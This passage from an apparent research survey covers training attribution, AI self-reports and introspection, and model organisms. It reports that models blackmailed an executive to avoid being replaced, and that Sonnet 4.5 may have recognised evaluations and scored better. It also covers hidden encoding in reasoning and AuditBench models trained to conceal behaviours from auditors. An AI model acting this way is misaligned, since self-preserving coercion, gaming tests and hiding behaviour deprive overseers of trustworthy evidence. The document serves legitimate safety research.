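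The copy that trained on symbols took 70 epochs to master three-step questions, and the other copy took 13,055. The slower copy then mastered four-step questions in only 8 epochs, perhaps because it had already built general machinery for following chains. Its earlier test scores neither support this explanation nor rule it out. During the 13,055 epochs, it never got more than 3 of 40 four-step test questions right, and at the end it got none, but the machinery could have existed without yet affecting the answers.

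Lam-Muir therefore trained probes to read the correct answer from the model's activations on questions it couldn't yet answer. For the English-like questions, the probe was right 5.6% of the time, compared with 4.8% for guessing from how common each answer was and 2.5% for a probe on an untrained model. For the symbolic questions, the probe was right 10.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for both alternatives. So the activations contained a little information about the answer before the model could give it, but the probes can't show whether the model used it.

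Changes in the probe's accuracy over the 13,055 epochs were impossible to interpret, because a question dropped out of the test as soon as the model learned to answer it. Suppose a probe is right on 50% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Its average accuracy is 30% at first. Once the model has learned the easy questions, only the hard ones remain and the average falls to 10%, even if the information in the activations hasn't changed. Lam-Muir looked for a fixed set of unanswered questions that covered each of the forty possible answers at least twice, but found none that lasted for even two successive checkpoints.

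The study concludes that "observation still does not identify what computation training acquired", because neither the scores nor the probes could distinguish a model that follows the chain step by step from one that has learned another way to get the answers. This conclusion doesn't depend on the ratio of 13,055 to 70. Each format had only one training run, so another pair of runs might give a very different ratio. The two formats also differed in vocabulary, grammar, word order and length, so the study can't show which of these made the English-like questions so much harder to learn.

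Lam-Muir recommends intervening on the intermediate steps. If the model has computed that Ann's brother is Bob, an experimenter could replace its internal record of Bob with one of Carl. A model that follows the chain should then name the neighbour of Carl's teacher. Repeating the test on checkpoints from the long stretch could show whether the model was following chains before it could answer four-step questions.

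## How can one find out which part of training caused a behaviour?

The training questions for Lam-Muir's two models differed in several ways. To find out which difference made one model so much slower, someone would have to change one difference at a time and train again. Claims about what caused a behaviour need the same kind of test. A part of training caused a behaviour if the model would have behaved differently had that part been different.

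### Causes as comparisons

Let m be some measurement of a trained model, such as how often it mentions goblins. For training data D and a part z of those data,

effect of z = m(model trained on D) − m(model trained on D without z)

A comparison between models trained with and without a part of training depends on what replaces that part. For example, a developer who removes a reward could train for fewer steps or use another reward instead, and the two choices might have different results.

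A small effect doesn't show that z couldn't produce the behaviour, because the rest of the data may be enough. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a language model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of its answers to questions on other subjects were then harmful, a pattern known as emergent misalignment. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate, and training on only a random 5% produced a slightly higher rate than training on them all. Almost any small batch of the bad advice could cause the behaviour, so almost no small batch was necessary.

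### Training in general and the run that happened

The model with two weights, which outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows why a question about one training example can have two answers. Its training data had inputs that were both 1 or both 0. Suppose we add an example with inputs 1, 0 and the correct output 1. Only the weights 1 and 0 now fit all the data, so every run ends there. If we remove the new example and train again from the same starting weights, the runs end in different places:

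| Output for inputs 1, 0 | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the new example | 1 | 1 |
| Trained without it | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Effect of the example | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The example's effect on the model from run A was 0.3. Estimating the effect of such an example in general requires averaging over possible starting weights, and the average for these two sets is 0.55.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, point out that earlier methods of data attribution could answer only the general question. If a method predicts a model's output from the training data alone, its average squared error is

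(prediction − average output over runs)² + variance between runs

A better method can shrink the first term but not the second. Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second term by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data, so that only the choice of data can change the result. A method that gives the right answer for each run can also answer the general question by averaging over runs, but the average doesn't show what happened in any one run. A company choosing data for its next model needs the general answer, while an investigator asking why a deployed model misbehaved usually needs the answer for the run that produced it.

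A training example can also have a large effect that doesn't show up in the average. Suppose that every run scores 50% on some test when the example is present, and that without it half the runs score 0% and half score 100%. Removing the example doesn't change the average, but it would matter a great deal to a developer who trains only once. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) found images of handwritten digits whose removal from the training data greatly changed the spread of results between runs but hardly changed the average, and they confirmed this by retraining.

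Attribution scores can also depend on the order of the training data. *f-INE* (2025) reports that three common attribution methods gave the same example a high score when it appeared early in training and a much lower score when it appeared late. This reverses the usual pattern, in which later data have more influence, so a score from one run may be unreliable for another.

### Estimates without retraining

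Nobody can retrain a large model once for every training example. The most common shortcut is the influence function, which estimates from the finished model how its weights would change if one of its N training examples were missing:

change in weights ≈ (1/N) × H⁻¹ × ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the slope of the loss on the missing example, and H describes how sharply the average loss over all N examples curves around the trained weights. For example, a model with one weight w and a loss of (w − x)²/2 on each number x learns the average of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so its trained weight is 6. If 10 is removed, the slope is 6 − 10 = −4 and H is 1, so the estimated change in the weight is −4/5 = −0.8. Retraining on the other four numbers gives a weight of 5, a change of −1. The estimate would be closer with more numbers.

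The estimate can fail completely in the two-weight model. The finished model fits the added example perfectly, so the slope of its loss on that example is zero. The estimated effect is therefore also zero, although retraining changed the output by 0.3 or 0.8.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that influence functions often poorly match the results of retraining in neural networks. They argue that the estimates instead approximate well how the finished model would change if we removed the example but kept the model's predictions close to what they are now. For the two-weight model, that change is indeed zero, because the finished weights also fit the remaining data.

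Bae and colleagues traced the mismatch to five sources. Three arise because influence functions and retraining answer different questions. Influence functions start from the finished model rather than new random weights, assume that the weights stay close to where they are, and leave out the progress that a partly trained model would make with more training. The other two sources are calculation errors, which were at least ten times smaller for most networks. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted this interpretation when it applied the method to large language models.

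Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, works backwards through every step of the actual training run to calculate how a slight change in each example's weighting would have affected the result. They tested it by removing a random 1% of a language model's fine-tuning data and retraining. The predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. But explaining each output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. The method also becomes less accurate when a larger share of the data is removed, because it extrapolates from very small changes.

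Estimates that need less computation can still identify training examples that affect behaviour. Paulo and colleagues ranked their examples of bad career advice by estimated influence and retrained with 12 combinations of seed and data order. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the rate of harmful answers from 45% to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. A classifier that rated how harmful each example was did worse at choosing examples to remove. The influence scores worked best on the model used to compute them, so an example's influence depends on the model as well as on its content. *Concept Influence* (2026) found that training on only the highest-ranked 10 to 20% of a mixed dataset could make a model more "evil" than training on all of it.

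### Why Claude 4 models blackmailed

Developers often want to know which stage of training caused a behaviour, rather than which example. In 2025 Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon with one that had different goals. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 in 80% and GPT-4o in 15%. None of the models misbehaved when the emails contained no threat to the model and no conflict with its goals.

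These results show what triggered the blackmail but not why training had produced models that would respond in this way. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers considered three hypotheses:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged blackmail.
- Some other part of training, such as the part meant to improve its capabilities, had generalised badly.
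- The safety training had a gap, and in situations it didn't cover, Claude fell back on habits from pretraining.

They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, whereas in the blackmail test it acted on its own. They think Claude treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and acted as it had learned that AIs in such stories act.

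Their first piece of evidence is the effect of the AI's name. In a test where Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved much less when the scenario called the AI "Claude" than when it used a random name. If safety training had encouraged the misconduct, one would expect more of it under the name Claude, because that training shapes the character called Claude. The result is good evidence against the first hypothesis, but it doesn't show where the behaviour under other names came from, and misbehaviour was still fairly common under the name Claude.

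The second piece of evidence comes from training on fiction. The researchers trained a base model, which had only been through pretraining, on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its models should behave. They didn't design the stories around blackmail or the other tests. After fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, this model misbehaved significantly less than one that hadn't been trained on the stories. Training on a larger collection that also included documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

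Kutasov and colleagues then checked whether further training would undo such improvements. They trained four versions of a smaller model with reinforcement learning. The versions that had already trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage, and even the version that hadn't seen those documents became better behaved. The researchers take this as evidence against the first two hypotheses, but they used only harmlessness tasks, so the experiment couldn't have revealed a problem with training for capabilities.

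Another of their results is better evidence against the second hypothesis. Models that had only pretraining and some fine-tuning on conversations blackmailed in more than 60% of tests, so reinforcement learning wasn't needed to produce the behaviour directly. It might still have contributed indirectly, because the conversations came from a production model's reinforcement learning run, and a model can learn another model's behaviours from text that doesn't mention them.

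The researchers also tested whether the safety training had a gap. They added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some of the harmlessness tasks, although the tools were of no use for the tasks. Models trained on this mixture improved faster on the blackmail test and others like it. This suggests that the lack of variety in the original training mattered, regardless of what the model was falling back on.

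### Whether a remedy reveals the cause

Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4 directly on situations like those in the tests. They generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant could have done something unethical but didn't. Training on these reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also reasoned about the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised a user facing a dilemma worked equally well, with about a tenth as much text as the first set.

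The comparison between 15% and 3% is good evidence that the reasoning in the responses made a difference, because the assistant behaved well in similar situations in both datasets. The researchers got similar results when they made the datasets the same size. This is evidence that training on such reasoning improves the model, but it doesn't show that a lack of it caused the original behaviour, just as aspirin relieving a headache doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused it.

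A remedy can even work without affecting the cause. Biderman and colleagues recall that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". OpenAI responded by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the images more diverse but did not change the model's bias.

Anthropic's public summary of the research was more specific than the third hypothesis. In it, the company said it believed the blackmail originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". An essay, *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, objects that the experiments don't support this. (Hyperstition, in this debate, is the idea that writing about dangerous AI helps to bring it about.) In the discussion below the essay, its author offers two other explanations. Claude may have learned from stories about people who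 blackmail each other and cast itself as a disgruntled employee, or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power. In either case, training on many stories about good AIs could have overwhelmed the original cause.

One commenter replied that the essay confused why Claude blackmailed with how to stop it. The essay emphasised that ethical advice worked better than stories, but a strong remedy can work even if it is unrelated to the cause. The commenter thought the stories were more informative, because they showed that what a model learns from such documents can affect its behaviour even after later training. That seems right, and it makes Anthropic's explanation more plausible, but it doesn't make text about evil AIs a more likely cause than text about humans who blackmail.

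Different experiments could separate these explanations. If each source were the only one, these would be the expected effects on the blackmail rate:

| Source of the blackmail | Add stories about good AIs | Remove text about bad AIs | Remove stories of human blackmail | Leave out reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about bad AIs | Falls | Falls | No change | No change |
| Stories of human blackmail | Falls | No change | Falls | No change |
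| A drive from reinforcement learning | Falls | No change | No change | Falls |

Anthropic ran the experiment in the first column, where all three explanations predict the same result. The experiments in the other columns each remove a suspected cause. If either of two sources could produce the behaviour alone, removing just one might change nothing, as with the bad career advice, so a thorough test would also remove both at once.

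### Changing the pretraining data

Removing text from pretraining means training a new model from the beginning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with models of 6.9 billion weights, and each run used about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most of the material about AI filtered out. They trained two more on the ordinary text with about 1% invented documents added, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

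They then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between a good action and a harmful one that would be useful to an AI with goals of its own. The invented documents covered situations like those in one set of questions. A second set came from textbooks, and they wrote no documents for it.

| Pretraining data | Harmful choices, situations covered by the documents | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
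|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The second row comes closest to the experiment needed for the debate about Claude. Removing text about AI reduced harmful choices by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other, so such text was part of the cause in these models, though the filtered model still made many harmful choices. The filter also removed neutral and favourable text about AI, so the result can't show that the unfavourable portrayals caused the harmful choices. Adding more unfavourable portrayals had a small effect on the first set of questions and none on the second.

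Adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced harmful choices by 36 points on the first set, more than twice as much as filtering out the suspected cause did. A researcher who had tried only this remedy, and used its effect to estimate how much harm the existing text had done, would have greatly overestimated that harm.

All four models then went through identical fine-tuning for chat. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs now also did better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. The documents about badly behaved AIs had opposite effects before and after fine-tuning,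 so a claim about the effects of part of pretraining has to specify the training that came afterwards.

The researchers could run only one random seed per condition, so a difference of 6 points could easily be chance. The evidence that documents about well-behaved AIs help is much stronger, because the benefit also appeared in separate models trained on these documents only near the end of pretraining. It is less clear whether any of this applies to Claude, because the models studied are far smaller, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than working through a company's email and deciding to threaten someone.

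### Training on the test

Anthropic trained two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on invented dilemmas similar to the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models, which had not been trained on them.

Similarly, training the experimental models on the dilemmas lowered their scores for blackmail and sabotage but didn't reduce misbehaviour in a broader automated assessment. Training on ethical advice to users improved the results on both. Someone who compared the models only on the blackmail and sabotage tests would have thought the two methods about equally good.

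A simple calculation shows how much the training history can matter. Suppose that half of all models are well behaved in general, and that without special training 95% of these pass a blackmail test, compared with 20% of the others. A model that passes is then well behaved with a probability of

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 83%

If developers train on similar scenarios until 99% of the well-behaved models and 95% of the others pass, the probability is

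0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 51%

If a model has trained on scenarios similar to those in a test, passing the test provides almost no information about how the model behaves elsewhere. The transcripts might look the same whether or not it has trained on such scenarios, so a tester who doesn't know can't tell how much evidence the pass provides. Similarly, a tester who doesn't know which sums a model has seen can't rule out that it is using a lookup table.

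Sonnet 4.5 may also have recognised the tests. Alexa Pan noted on the Alignment Forum that it was much more likely than Sonnet 4 to mention in its reasoning that it thought it was being evaluated, and that this seemed to improve its results. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic found internal features that became active in response to the blackmail emails and seemed to represent that the emails were artificial. Suppressing these features increased misbehaviour in some cases, though the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Training on thousands of invented dilemmas might have taught Sonnet 4.5 to recognise such scenarios. To test that, Anthropic would have to train a copy without the dilemmas and see whether the features became less active.

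Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail test and others like it without training on such scenarios, which is better evidence of good behaviour in general. But a test can gradually lose its value even if its scenarios never enter the training data. Kutasov and colleagues used these tests to compare many versions of their datasets, and choosing the version that scores best favours methods that happen to suit the tests. Anthropic would need new scenarios that played no part in those choices to find out how much of the improvement is general.

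## What kind of evidence is a model's own account of itself?

OpenAI's staff could also have asked the goblin models why they kept mentioning goblins. The answer would have been behavioural evidence, but a model's statements about itself can also be about its mechanism or training history. For example, "I carried the one", given as an explanation of a sum, is a claim about mechanism, and "I was trained to talk like this" is a claim about training history. The strength of such a claim as evidence depends on how the model came to make it.

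### Three ways to give a true report

Suppose a model answers that 48 + 27 = 75 and explains that it added 8 and 7, wrote down 5 and carried the one. Suppose it did use this method. The explanation may have depended on a record the calculation left in the model's activations. The model may instead have inferred the explanation from its own output, as anyone who knows arithmetic could. Or it may have repeated one of the many explanations of addition in its training text that mention carrying. In the last two cases, the model would have given the same explanation even if it had used a completely different method.

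Different experiments can separate these possibilities:

| Experiment | Access | Inference from outputs | Repetition of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the internal state but not the text | Report changes | No change | No change |
| Give the same transcript to another model | Other model does worse | Other model does as well | Other model does as well if its training was similar |
| Train without descriptions of the property | Report survives | Report survives | Report disappears |

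*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets a stricter standard for introspection. The report must be accurate and must depend on the state it describes, and this dependence must not come from the model reading text it has already written. The model must also have registered something about the state before reporting it. If an experimenter stimulates a model to say "love" and asks what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" because of the stimulation. That report would be accurate and would depend on the stimulation, but the model need not have registered anything about its state beforehand.

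### Tendencies that training never described

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a tendency, such as making risky decisions, and the models could then describe the tendency when asked. The fine-tuning data contained no description for them to repeat, and a model that answers in a new conversation has no earlier choices to infer the tendency from.

Something inside the models must therefore have linked the behaviour to the description, but the models needn't have observed the behaviour's cause to describe the behaviour. Fine-tuning might have made them adopt a bolder persona that both takes risks and calls itself a risk-taker. A follow-up, *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), found that a single steering vector could reproduce the full effect, which fits this explanation well.

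A model's self-report can also diverge from its behavior. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, combined one direction that changed how much risk a model took with another that changed its self-report of how much risk it would take. When they reversed one of the two, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89% of the combinations they tried.

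Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, and the models reported those weights accurately. A bolder character can't explain this result. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the reports may come from knowledge stored during training rather than from monitoring the decision as it happens.

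In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from the same data. The first model did better, so it was probably using information that wasn't in the data. This advantage doesn't extend to everything about a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study of grammar in which models' stated judgments matched their own token probabilities no better than other models' probabilities.

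### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey tested whether a model has access to its internal state by changing that state directly. He computed a steering vector for each of 50 words. He told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into it, added a vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before mentioning the concept and then named it correctly.

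Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The injections didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model couldn't have learned from its training text which trials had an injection, and it hadn't written anything that would let it infer the answer, so this is good evidence that it has some access to its internal states.

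In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's answer where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that answer, the model said it had meant to use the word. The model's report depended on its earlier activations, so an experimenter could make the report false by changing them.

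In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen detected 54% of injections and Llama 32%, but neither named the right concept in more than 14% of trials at any layer. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". The models seemed to detect that something was unusual and then guess what it was. At one of the settings where detection worked best, Qwen also answered yes in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It answered yes more often when asked about injected thoughts, so a tendency to say yes explains only part of the result.

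To find out what the models were detecting, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported injected thoughts in these trials. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from injection. This could be explained by a general sensitivity to anything odd, or by a simple rule that triggers a report when activations become unusually large.

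Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, designed a task that such a rule couldn't solve. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text and asked the model which position they had changed. They scored only the first token of its answer. Three models averaged between 44% and 66% correct, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers had selected concepts that the models located well, so the rates for typical concepts are probably lower. Llama also reported a position in 37% of trials without an injection.

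They then found two groups of attention heads that contribute to the answer. "Gate" heads affect whether the model reports a change, and "router" heads affect which position it names. When they copied gate outputs from one run and router outputs from another, with the injection at a different position in each, the model usually named the injection position from the router run. This is much better evidence about how the report arises than accuracy alone.

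Locating an injection may require very little self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to identify which of nine sentences they had altered inside OLMo 3 32B. Early in pretraining, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of pretraining, the model was right 89.6% of the time. A probe could do better than chance even on a network with random weights. An injection evidently leaves a trace that is easy to detect, and a model that learns to detect it may still be unable to report how it adds two numbers.

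### Reasoning that leaves out the hint

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer, researchers ask the same question with and without a hint, such as a suggested answer from the user. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Earlier tests by another team had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The figures depend on what counts as an acknowledgement, and three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Models trained to reason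 seem to be better than others at acknowledging hints. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that three of them described such hints much more reliably than models like GPT-4o.

These tests are better at exposing an incomplete report than at confirming a complete one. If the hint changed the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning left out a cause. But the hint is part of the prompt, so a model that mentioned every hint would score 100% even if it couldn't tell which hints had changed its answers.

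A model's written reasoning can also mislead in ways that hint tests won't detect. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three problems and a test for each. First, a model may reach an answer before writing a justification for it, which hint tests can reveal. Second, it may need the extra computation that writing allows, even though the words don't describe that computation. Researchers can check for this by altering the reasoning and seeing whether performance falls as expected. Third, the model may encode hidden information in its choice of words, in which case paraphrasing the reasoning should lower its performance.

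Davies and Bearman report that no leading developer publishes results for all three. Written reasoning is also becoming less useful as evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra. Compared with earlier models, it can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning and is better at controlling what its reasoning contains.

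An explanation can still be useful even if it omits some causes. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues (2026) asked other models to predict how Qwen 3 32B would behave. The predicting models' accuracy rose from 71% to 81% when they could read Qwen's explanations. The explanations therefore contained information about Qwen's behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show how Qwen obtained it.

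### A standard for claims about access

A hint may influence the computation that produces an explanation even if the explanation never mentions the hint. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, September 2026) proposed a standard for deciding whether it did. Eftekharizadeh gave four small models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three of the models, this sentence raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, the models credited the expert in at most 6.4% of cases.

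Researchers usually offer three signatures as evidence that an explanation uses a cause like this. Each has another possible explanation, and the standard requires a control that would reveal it:

| Signature | Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the cue's effect on the explanation | Those components matter for producing any text | Test components of the same kind, layer and general importance |
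| Copying activations from the answering run changes the explanation | Any foreign activations would change it | Copy from a run with a different cue, and from one with neutral text of the same length |
| A direction in the activations predicts the cue | The information is there but the explanation doesn't use it | Edit along that direction, then along one fitted in the same way to shuffled cue labels |

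Only the excess over the control counts:

specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control

Copying activations from the answering run moved the model's prediction for the start of its explanation by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself. In the second control, the copied activations came from a run in which the expert had chosen a different answer, and the prediction still moved by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on what the expert had said.

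The third control, a direction fitted to shuffled labels, was just as important. In Llama-3.2-3B, one direction predicted the cue almost perfectly, and removing it had a tiny but clear effect on the explanation. Removing a random direction with similar geometry had a smaller effect, so an ordinary control would have supported the claim. But removing the shuffled-label direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the original effect, and the standard requires less than half.

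None of the three main models passed. A fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one measure, but the real edits to its activations were about three times as large as those in one control and twelve times as large as those in the other. Changing the expert's choice also changed whether the expert agreed with the model's answer, so the model might have been responding to the disagreement. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that access is "not established", because the explanation could depend on the cue in ways he didn't test.

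This standard is demanding, but other experiments suggest that it can be met. Zou and colleagues' experiment with the router heads resembles the second control, since they copied activations from runs that differed only in the position of the injection. The model usually reported the position from the run that supplied the activations.

### How training changes the weight of a report

A report is evidence for a state only if the model is more likely to give it when the state is present:

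odds after the report = odds before × P(report if present) / P(report if absent)

If training makes a model give the same report in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the report provides no evidence about which case is true. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) measured these probabilities for injected concepts in three versions of Gemma 3 27B: the model after pretraining only, the finished chat model, and the chat model with the direction in its activations that produces refusals removed. The last two columns below show what a tester should conclude if half of all trials have an injection.

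| Version | Says yes, injection | Says yes, no injection | Chance of injection after "yes" | Chance of injection after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | About 40% | 42.3% | 49% | 51% |
| Chat model | 10.8% | 0% | Near 100% | 47% |
| Chat model without refusal direction | 63.8% | 7.3% | 90% | 28% |

The pretrained model's answers provide no evidence, whether "yes" or "no". The chat model's "yes" is excellent evidence, but its "no" is almost uninformative. Removing the refusal direction makes "yes" a little less reliable and "no" much more informative. As with the blackmail tests, a tester would need to know the model's history to judge how much evidence its answer provides.

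A separate model whose training stages are public began to distinguish the two kinds of trial after it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Training on the better answers alone didn't produce this ability. No single subject in the training data was necessary, so a developer could change how reliable a model's self-reports are without including any examples about introspection.

A model's claims about its training history are even easier to distort, because the model can learn them from documents. Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on opposite accounts of OpenAI's grader. Both copies had been through the same reinforcement learning run, but they would probably have given opposite answers about how OpenAI graded them.

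Training can lead a model to claim feelings or to deny them. Pretraining text is full of human descriptions of pain and joy, which a model can reproduce whether or not it feels anything. Developers also train models to deny having feelings, and DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, ranked 115 models by how often they denied it. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that such statements aren't evidence about experience if training produced them. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, tested models' denials by using classifiers on their activations, and found no clear sign that the models believed they had feelings. But a model's belief about its feelings could also come from training.

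Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, injected into Qwen2.5-32B a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness and other states. The model named pain in none of 2,880 trials, although a probe could distinguish pain from sadness almost perfectly. The direction did affect the model's choices. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials with the pain direction and at most 29% with the sadness direction. Removing the model's trained denial of feelings didn't make it report pain. With extra training, two smaller models learned to name the injected state in every test. That training made their reports excellent evidence that the direction was active, but no better as evidence that the models felt pain.

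## Do findings from models trained to misbehave carry over to other models?

Ferrara could score Qwen's answers about pain because the experiment had put the pain direction into the activations. An auditor examining a deployed chatbot has no known answer to check against, so if she finds no hidden goal, she can't tell whether the chatbot has none or she missed it.

To test whether a method can find a property, researchers train a model to have that property and then check whether the method finds it. They call such a model a **model organism**, a term from biology. A talk on *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* compares the approach to studies in which scientists reproduce a disease in mice to understand it. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal from researchers at Anthropic, made the main argument for the approach. It argued that a model that is very good at deceiving people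 will also evade tests for deception, so researchers should begin with models they have designed to be deceptive. They can then measure how often a method catches the deception, and vary the training to see what makes deception more likely.

### What the approach assumes

An auditor who finds the planted goal in nine out of ten model organisms can expect similar success on other models only if she assumes that a property installed on purpose works the same way inside a model, and shows the same signs, as one that arose by itself. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) points out that researchers usually leave this assumption unstated.

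Findings from models trained to misbehave could easily fail to carry over to other models. A model fine-tuned only on conversations full of goblins might carry as clear a trace of its training as a model fine-tuned on false facts about cakes, while GPT-5.5 might not. An auditor might then find the goblin habit in the first model and miss it in GPT-5.5, even if both mentioned goblins equally often. Similar behaviour can also have different causes inside different models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that removing a "misalignment" direction found in a model trained on insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice more harmful.

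Some experiments don't depend on the assumption that findings carry over to other models. *On model organisms 1* distinguishes studying a model to learn what an intervention does from studying it to learn about the same property in other models. For example, one model made deceptive by a certain kind of training is enough to show that such training can produce deception.

Francis Rhys Ward's *Three types of model organism* (2026) describes another way to avoid this problem, which is to build a worst case by planting a behaviour that is harder to find than any natural one. A method that finds the planted behaviour should then also find the natural ones, whatever their mechanisms. However, it is difficult to show that the planted behaviour is harder to find.

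### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms to compare auditing methods. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays PRISM-4, a fictional AI model, and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

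To install each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of these models confessed to their trained behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. The researchers therefore used an automated attacker to extract confessions from a model playing the same role, and had another model rewrite the answers without the confessions. They trained some of the models to imitate the rewritten answers. They trained the others with a method called KTO, using the rewritten answers as examples to follow and the confessions as examples to avoid. The models trained with KTO confessed less. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of installing them and two kinds of training against confession produced 56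 models.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and set the model's system prompt, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess described the hidden behaviour. The agent had 16 runs on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

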